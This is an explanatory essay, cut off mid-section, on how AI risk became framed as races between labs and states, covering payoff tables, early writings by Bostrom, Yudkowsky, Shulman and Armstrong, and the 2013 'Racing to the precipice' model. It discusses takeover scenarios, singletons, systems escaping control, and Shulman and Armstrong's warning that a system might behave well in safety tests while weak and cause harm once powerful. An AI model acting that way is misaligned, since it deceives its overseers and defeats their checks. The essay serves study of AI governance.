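# How AI risk came to be framed as a question of international competition and governance

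## What the framing claims and the terms it uses

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of the argument, made by a small number of researchers from the early 2000s, that machines far more capable than any then in existence might one day cause human extinction. Much of their early work treated the danger as an engineering problem, and asked how to build such a machine so that it does what its makers intend. Some of them added that engineering would not be enough, because whoever builds the machine will probably have rivals and therefore a reason to skip precautions.

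By 2018 the argument about rivals had institutions, funders and a research agenda. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). *AI Governance* distinguishes the new field, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI systems, from the older field of AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build systems that behave as intended. On this view, the two fields together cover all the work that beneficial AI requires.

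### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the claim, made by Dafoe, that advanced AI could bring extreme power and wealth to those who possess it. A large gain from being ahead of others is what defines a technology race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest form of the claim, using the phrase *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Such a lead is hard to picture if AI improves slowly, so the claim usually appears with that of an *intelligence explosion*, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems can improve AI systems. A developer a few months ahead when the explosion began might finish it with the equivalent of many years' lead.

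In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at the AI company OpenAI, rested their case only on the ordinary advantages of arriving first: patents and trade secrets, first pick of scarce chips and researchers, and customers who find it costly to switch. They also admitted that the advantage may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better. If that holds for AI, the rest of the argument is much weaker. The argument does not, however, require the competition to have an end. Firms may have to keep ahead of one another indefinitely, and they still have a reason to hurry while the gaps between them stay small.

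Precautions take time and money. A careful developer tests a system, studies its likely effects on society, sometimes does new research to make it reliable, and has to be willing to delay the release or drop the project. A rival that skips these steps can use the same resources to release its system sooner.

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Courts and regulators can make a company pay for some of that harm, but no more than it can afford, so a firm may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more than it owns. Dafoe treats all the extreme risks of AI as externalities that spill across borders and generations, while the gain goes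 to the winner.

Each competitor therefore has reason to take a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid. The usual name for this pressure to trade safety for speed is *race dynamics*. Appeals to conscience have limited effect because a developer who slows down alone may lose. The argument concludes that the competitors need an agreement, or an institution that can hold them to one. Dafoe argues that building the right institutions is plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks, and that without them it may take "a technical miracle" to come through safely.

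### Two developers and a prize

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to see. Suppose that developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and nobody gets hurt, so each can expect 50. If only one hurries, the hasty developer is certain to win, but its system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The hasty developer can then expect 80 and the careful one 0. If both hurry, each has an even chance at a prize that is 20 per cent likely to vanish, which is worth 40. A's expected gain comes first in each cell:

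| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A hurries | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by hurrying whether B takes care (80 against 50) or hurries (40 against 0). B can reason the same way, so both hurry, and each expects 40 instead of the 50 it would have expected if both had taken care. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. It is also a prisoner's dilemma, because hurrying is better for each side whatever the other does. The table leaves out the public, which wins no prize in any outcome but goes from no risk of disaster if both take care to a one-in-five chance if both hurry.

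If the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent, hurrying past a careful rival is worth only 40, less than the 50 from mutual care, so neither developer wants to hurry if the other is careful. But a careful developer who faces a hasty one still gets nothing, while hurrying too would be worth 20. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, and with these numbers A should take care only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

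Much of the disagreement over AI races is about which of these situations the world is in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between the United States and China for superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) is a trust dilemma. They dispute the advice that America must get there first, which assumes that superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, they argue, a rival state has reason to attack the project before it finishes, a system that escapes control threatens the country that made it, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own government. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one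 in nine.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give a case that is awkward for their argument. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cares above all about national survival, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, will build superintelligence. They answer that the calculation changes once each side has good reason to believe that the other is holding back. This is why *verification*, which means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, is important in this literature.

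*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. Two firms adjust their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The paper compares racing at full speed with pausing whenever AI gets too far ahead of safety. A strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, only pausing is when the risk is high, and either can be when the risk is in between.

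Real competitors also meet more than once, so they can build trust and retaliate against cheats. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is. They ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, have not generally raced to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive to sell. On this account, institutions can change race dynamics, as the founders of AI governance hoped.

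### If the problem is mainly technical

Someone who regards AI risk as an engineering problem can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it matters. If precautions take almost no time or effort, developers gain nothing by hurrying, and the dilemma disappears. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe with any amount of effort, developers who promise to be careful can do little except wait.

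Dafoe describes a range of opinion on how much it would cost to make AI safe. Optimists think that spending perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of a system's development cost on safety would reliably prevent catastrophe. People in the middle expect it to take something like 10 to 100 per cent, and disagree about whether profit, lawsuits and public anger after early accidents will make developers pay it. Pessimists expect safety to cost more than development itself, and compare the task to a Moon landing without a single test launch. Higher estimates strengthen the case for governance, because there is more to gain by cheating when safety is expensive. That case therefore rests partly on an engineering judgement that engineers disagreed about in 2018.

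AI could be dangerous even if it worked exactly as designed. For example, it could upset the balance between nuclear powers faster than they could adjust, making an accidental war more likely. Dafoe calls such risks systemic, and developers cannot remove them by taking more care in the laboratory.

### Firms, states and armies

An *AI race* is a competition between firms or states to build more capable AI first. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two such races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled". The differences between them affect which remedies could work. Governments can regulate companies, fine them and hear lawsuits against them, and companies can agree on safety standards while competing on everything else.

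States have no government above them, so they face the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the term to the political scientist John Herz in 1950 and its game-theoretic treatment to Robert Jervis in 1978. In that treatment, each state has an incentive to arm whatever the others do. Mutual restraint would be better for them all, but nobody can enforce it. Bostrom's term *singleton* means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could enforce such restraint.

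An *arms race* is narrower still, because it is a military competition, and rivalry over AI may not qualify. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, so countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies without being in an arms race. Scharre uses a test from the scholar Michael Wallace, who looked for defence spending that grows by more than 10 per cent a year in real terms, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. Much of the money in AI was also never military. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, cited an estimate that private investors in North America put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Scharre also warns that commanders who believe they are in a race may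 cut testing and field unsafe systems, even if the competition doesn't meet the definition of an arms race.

People often confuse the race between laboratories with the race between countries. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI research because laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" with one another. According to *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), some US senators and chief executives responded by urging America to step up its race against China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that American AI firms gain government patronage when economic and national security goals are presented as a single arms race with China. The two races also depend on each other. Anthropic, an American AI company, concluded in 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, in a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic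 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A pact among American firms would leave Chinese firms free to continue, so regulating the industry becomes a matter of diplomacy.

### From Good to Dafoe

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 2002 Bostrom popularized the term *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, published a long chapter on AI as a global risk in 2008, and the researcher Carl Shulman wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled the worry about haste mathematically. One variable in their model, *enmity*, is how much a team believes it loses when another team succeeds first. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*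 in 2014. Dafoe drafted the research agenda in July 2017 and released its first full version on 27 August 2018. Its questions for researchers included when governments might *securitize* AI, that is, come to treat it as a matter of national security.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A chronology gives the order of events but does not explain why the argument took hold. The early texts show when and how their writers reasoned, but little about who found them persuasive. Formal models identify the assumptions the conclusion needs, but cannot show that real laboratories satisfy them. Historical comparisons, above all with nuclear weapons, show where writers got their expectations, and readers can check them against what happened. Grant records and staff lists show who paid whom and who worked together. Government documents show when officials took an interest. Surveys give some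 idea of how widely people share the worry, and strategy games give some idea of how people behave in a simulated race. Scholars have also studied the language of the race and asked whether the people behind the early work form an *epistemic community*, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge and who seek to inform policy.

Neither texts nor records establish a cause by themselves. If an argument was published years before anyone funded it, funding did not create it, but may still explain why it spread when other arguments from the same years did not.

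## Early writings on AI, states and coordination, 2002 to 2017

Early writing about rival states and world-ending technology was mostly about nanotechnology. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes building machines atom by atom, according to the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The paper lists the ways humanity might suddenly die out in rough order of probability, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might turn off.

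Bostrom feared that two roughly equal powers with advanced nanotechnology would build up weapons, because each would gain by escalating, and would then fight, because each would gain by striking first. Predicting this might not prevent it, since people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

*Existential Risks* has no comparable account of a race to build AI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, since it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology. His general rule was *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought a technology with large commercial potential probably could not be stopped. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that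 destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could cause an existential catastrophe.

The paper nonetheless made much of the case people later made about AI and states, but about nanotechnology. Bostrom asked what a majority of countries would gain by banning a dangerous technology if "some less scrupulous countries" went ahead, and called for a framework for international action. If persuasion failed, Bostrom argued, a powerful state or coalition should be ready to use force against a country that refused to join. Bostrom also welcomed inventions that help attack and defence equally when responsible countries make them, because they add to those countries' lead over their enemies. Yet the paper also recommends moving gradually from security through national strength towards an international system that can prevent arms races, so supporters of a treaty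 and supporters of American supremacy could both quote it.

The singleton appears in the 2002 paper only in an appendix about evolution. Bostrom (2006) devoted a short essay, *What is a Singleton?*, to the concept. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces. All of these can solve global coordination problems, among which Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first.

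Bostrom thought the world could reach a singleton by agreement, perhaps after a terrible war, or one group could win a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and stop everyone else from catching up. A singleton created in advance, he thought, might share the benefits more fairly than one created by a victor. A bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation because there would be no rival states to overtake it or accept its refugees. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

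### Yudkowsky's doubts about global agreement

AI became the main subject in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter called *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that had existed in draft since August 2006. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group does not cooperate, a majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most voters, legislators or countries, and a local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place.

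Yudkowsky thought strategies that need everyone's cooperation were impossible, including most attempts to halt a technology. He compared waiting for every AI project to behave well to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. A majority could still achieve something if no single careless project could do global damage. In that case, the law might require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI friendly, or punish those whose systems cause harm. But building a movement takes decades, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

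The choice depended on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the first mind to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, mainly determines the future. Humans had such an advantage over chimpanzees, though their lead was tiny in evolutionary terms. If AI has one too, a single team can determine the outcome. It needs to get friendly AI right only once, but it must do so on the first try and before anyone else builds a system to a lower standard.

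Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he also argued that preparing for them was the cautious choice. He reasoned that a team that prepared for a jump that never came could switch to persuading the majority, while a plan made for slow progress would fail catastrophically if there were a jump.

The belief that the first AI will decide everything can lead to technical work by a small group instead of AI governance, as it did for Yudkowsky in 2008. The organisation that grew out of that work later took a different view. A talk that draws on its research, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to monitor AI and enforce bans on large-scale training, the kind of plan Yudkowsky had considered impossible. Possible penalties include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure.

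### Shulman and Armstrong on the next Manhattan Project

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how far AI resembles the case of nuclear weapons. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow time to make it safe. Believers in an intelligence explosion replied that regulation would fail because countries compete with one another, and some of them pointed to past failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, cite the paper both for the risk that states will pursue AI for unprecedented military and economic strength and for the idea of worldwide surveillance to catch rogue projects.

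Two years later Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in a long abstract for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of scholarly essays. The abstract contains nearly every step of the argument that researchers in AI governance later adopted.

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect robot soldiers to give a country much of an advantage. A country with slightly older weapons can still deter a neighbour with better drones, because it may also have nuclear missiles. They were concerned with the speed of research. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use that time to start an intelligence explosion.

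The faster AI makes research, the further behind a rival falls during any delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's intelligence explosion begins six months after the leader's. If AI makes research 100 times faster, the rival ends up 50 years behind, measured at the old pace. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the rival is one year behind and can still use its missiles. Shulman and Armstrong thought the leader would be much more likely to be able to disarm a nuclear power safely if it were many technological generations ahead than if it were one generation ahead.

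To judge whether one state could be so far ahead, they looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps run from three to eight years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Leads of that length would be more than enough. But espionage did help the Soviet Union catch up, which gives some reason for doubt, since a computer program is easier to steal than a uranium plant.

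Shulman and Armstrong also argued that AI could be dangerous during development, before anyone used it as a weapon. Physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere, but informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious risk to everyone, a choice they might face with AI. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a system could behave well in safety tests while it was weak, then do great harm once it had more power.

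They also tried to identify where speed and safety would conflict, which few of the other early texts do. More computing power speeds up progress by letting AI systems work faster or in larger numbers, but people can then no longer supervise the work in detail. Systems that have to decide at that pace need very general decision rules, which are harder to predict and constrain. Such conflicts create a collective action problem, and Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers most optimistic or careless about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. If so, the average government's caution matters less than that of the least cautious serious competitor.

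They thought arms control would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb requires rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might no longer care about sanctions. Ordinary AI also brings large economic and humanitarian gains, so few governments would restrict it because of a distant and novel danger.

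Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control. They thought early AI systems might help verify compliance. Alternatively, if AI gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could impose safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" from then on. This would resemble Bostrom's idea of a singleton established through victory. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that a national monopoly might end in permanent totalitarianism.

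Their point about inspection has held up least well. Plans to ban large-scale training assume that the most dangerous projects need a lot of hardware, which inspectors can look for. The abstract also contains little about companies. An online commenter asked whether a corporate arms race should be considered too, and mentioned IBM's Blue Brain project.

### If nobody can check a treaty

Others saw the difficulty of inspection as a reason to go faster. The legal scholar John McGinnis, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), saw a global agreement on AI-driven weapons as the only realistic alternative to one country giving them up alone. He expected such an agreement to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and wrote that international institutions could not verify a ban. According to Perry and Uuk, he proposed instead that the United States greatly accelerate research on friendly AI. His proposal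 is an early version of the argument for making sure that the right side wins, and it concerns safety as well as power.

The philosopher David Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether the armed forces or another part of the government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. One conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it suggests that people outside the small group of AI-risk writers found this reasoning easy to accept.

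In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" that would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until humanity understood the subject better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, monitor the world through surveillance systems, and have a strong built-in reluctance to increase its own intelligence. Yudkowsky had already concluded that AIs with limited abilities make no difference unless they can stop AIs without such limits, which the nanny would be able to do. But someone would have to build it first, and other governments would then have to trust its builder. Perry and Uuk ask whether a legislature would ever pass such a plan, and whether the surveillance would stay within its original purpose.

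Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, considered the subject from a charitable donor's point of view. Tomasik expected governments to take over AI projects eventually, if necessary by confiscating them from companies such as Google, and argued that hostility between countries would then encourage risk-taking, hostile aims and errors of judgement. Tomasik's remedies included better treaties and verification, more trade, and less nationalism, because Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared which government won.

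Tomasik quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had held back a technology that the United States really wanted at the time and was able to pursue. Tomasik supported work on cooperation as a mainstream cause for donors who did not want to fund technical research on AI safety, but suspected that the technical research was worth more.

A friend had warned Tomasik that talk of an AI arms race might start one by making governments take the idea seriously sooner. Tomasik thought this danger was small, arguing that films had already made powerful AI familiar, that nobody can design inspections without telling governments what to inspect, and that governments that think about a problem decades ahead have time to negotiate. By 2013, Tomasik also thought that the prospect of an arms race made a more persuasive case for global cooperation than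 a general appeal to goodwill.

### *Superintelligence* and the argument over openness

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments together for a much larger readership. Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes hours or days, two projects are unlikely to make the transition at the same time, and the leader will probably gain that advantage. If it takes decades, several projects can advance together. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom leaned towards the faster cases.

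In Bostrom's account, a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if no such rival exists. The dynamic is likely to be worse when the competitors are close together or numerous, and milder when they share aims. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) treats these conditions mathematically. Bostrom wanted the competitors to collaborate, because they could then take more time, spend more on safety, avoid violent conflict, share ideas about control and divide the benefits more fairly. He also proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

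In a later revision of the essay, Tomasik questioned the argument about sharing ideas, because teams that don't share their safety methods also won't share ways to make AI more capable, which slows everyone down. Tomasik could not tell whether the net effect would be good or bad.

This became a practical question in December 2015, when a group of investors and researchers founded OpenAI and promised to publish its work. Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued that the best protection against misuse was to make AI available to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a monopoly. His argument addresses the fear of a single winner but not the fear of a close race, which wide access may make more likely.

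In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because their effects differ. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. Sharing safety techniques and goals also looked beneficial in the long term, but sharing code and science could become dangerous because it helps developers who are behind catch up.

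A developer's lead over its rivals is also the time it has for precautions. Suppose a reliable safety method delays a project by six months. A developer with a one-year lead can use the method and still finish first. If publishing its code has cut that lead to two months, it must choose between using the method and winning. Openness makes it harder for one developer to dominate, but it may also leave no developer able to slow down without losing its lead. Which danger matters more depends on how much one trusts the leader, and Bostrom did not offer a general answer. Goertzel, who also wrote about open-source AI in 2017, worried about wealth and political influence gathering in large corporations.

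By then Bostrom had begun to write about public policy with political researchers. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what is unusual about making policy given the prospect of superintelligence, and used the answer to work out what long-term AI policy should give extra weight to.

### Sudden takeoff, a single winner, and the price of safety

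The texts share a vocabulary, but they do not all depend on the same assumptions.

| Text | Sudden takeoff | Winner takes all | Speed costs safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One possibility | One danger among many | Not applied to AI |
| Bostrom, 2006 | Not needed | One route to a singleton | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Likely, and the case to plan for | Yes | Implied |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reasons |
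| Tomasik, 2013 | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Leans towards it | Depends on the takeoff | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2017 | Not needed | One danger among several | Yes |

As reported by Tomasik and by Perry and Uuk, McGinnis's argument assumes only that rivals want the technology and cannot check on one another.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the takeoff scenario in 2008, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book (2013). Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements, which firms across the economy make, copy and sell to one another, so one team's machine would have to outdo all of them together. He did think the whole economy might one day grow far faster, in which case an explosion could occur without a single winner because everyone would speed up together. Shulman and Armstrong's conclusion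 therefore requires a takeoff that is local as well as rapid, meaning that one project pulls far ahead while the others barely advance.

Yudkowsky took the objection seriously enough to give "local versus distributed" explosions their own section in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, and he called the subject as a whole an open problem. Hanson made a related complaint about *Superintelligence* in 2014, saying that Bostrom analysed the consequences of a sudden local takeoff at length but did not really argue that one should be expected. A more moderate version of the premise survives in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. That is much slower than hours or days, but still fast enough to worry a government.

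The claim that the winner takes all assumes that better technology would bring power over everyone else. For a state, this means overcoming nuclear deterrence, and the early writers could argue only that this was plausible. No state has ever been many technological generations ahead of a nuclear-armed enemy. Specialists were still debating the point in 2025, when RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* collected papers on whether advanced AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. If it mainly spreads destructive power, it is wrong to picture a race with one winner, and governments would have to worry about many dangerous actors at once.

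The trade-off between speed and safety received less scrutiny than speed or safety alone. Shulman and Armstrong called their list of conflicts between the two "a first-pass analysis", and said the collective action problem depended on such conflicts existing. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommends an online discussion of *Superintelligence* as broadly representative of the objections its staff had met. It describes these as arguments against the idea that the risks are important at all, and critics who reject that idea have no reason to ask how much precautions would slow development.

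Yet the case for coordination depends on this assumption more than any other, and none of these writers had measured how much taking care slows a developer down.

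## Formal models of a race to build AI

In October 2013 Armstrong and colleagues published *Racing to the precipice*, the first mathematical model of an AI race, as an eight-page technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute. It turns part of Shulman and Armstrong's verbal argument into a game and works out how much risk self-interested teams would take. The reader chooses the number that represents how much taking care sets a team back. The result follows from the model's premises and doesn't show that AI developers are in a race.

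For years there were few other formal models. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which also models a race to build AI, cites only two earlier formal studies. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Dafoe's 2018 agenda and the paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss competition without a formal model. Formal modelling therefore contributed little to the spread of the framing before 2018, beyond giving people one short report to cite.

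### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chooses 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

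The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions, not how good the teams are. A team that abandons every precaution adds one point to its score. That point seldom changes the result if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it matters far more than skill if they range from 0 to 0.1. When µ is near 0, the teams take no precautions at all.

The solution is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), and it depends on what the teams know about their capabilities.

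### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it.

The teams all have the same information, so in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One team could then lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

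- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. With two teams this is easy to see, because the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length µ, and the cut lets the team overtake it in an extra ε/µ of cases. The answer is the same for larger n. There are more rivals to pass, but passing one helps only if all the others are already behind.
- Winning is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the better chance of winning is worth ε × se/µ.
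- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team is completely safe. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, s = 0.5. If both teams had chosen 0.8 instead, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so each would cut. If both had chosen 0.3, the same cut would gain 0.003 and still lose 0.005, so each would add precautions. The race to the bottom stops partway because winning is worth less when the winner's AI is likely to fail.

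*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 model, gives a formula for each team's average payoff. In this example the payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both teams had been completely safe.

### When teams know their strength

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, while a weak one has a chance only if it takes risks. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, safety is half of capability. The strongest team still wins, so a disaster becomes likely only when every team is weak. The overall risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if it is greater.

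If all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To draw level, the second team must set its safety level Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it receives s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without tempting its rival to overtake. When e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more gives no risk. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e. If µ is greater than e, the risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

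These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge raises the risk. In the first row, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, are perfectly safe. If each team learns only its own capability, the risk rises to a third, because weak teams find out that they are weak. If the teams learn everyone's capabilities, the risk rises to five-twelfths, because two teams are within one point of each other in three races out of four, and the leader cuts its safety in all of those races.

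In the second row, by contrast, public information is safer than private information. A team that knows only its own capability can never be sure of its lead, and even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only two-thirds. When capabilities are public, the leader learns in a quarter of races that it is at least 0.5 ahead, so it can be completely safe. The body of the report shows that the abstract's general statement that more information means more danger is too strong.

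### Fewer teams, less enmity or a longer lead

Going from two teams to five in the last two rows raises the no-information risk from 1/2 to 4/5. Each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar result from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

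When teams have private information, having more of them can lower the risk instead of raising it. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, five teams face a higher risk than two (72 per cent against 56). With µ = 4, five teams face a slightly lower risk (4.0 per cent against 4.7), because it is unlikely that all five will be weak.

Less enmity always reduces the risk in the 2013 model. For two teams with no information and µ = 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from one-half to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They also suggested favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They were less sure what to do about information, since secrecy might reduce the risk in some cases but would make it harder to build trust.

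In the public-information result, the leader's safety rises with its lead, so someone who wants one country far ahead can cite the same equations as someone who wants a treaty. Whether a larger lead is safer depends on how the laggard behaves. In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off using the technology unless it catches up. But according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), this model also implies that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

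### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of their simplifications in a footnote, and each could change the answer.

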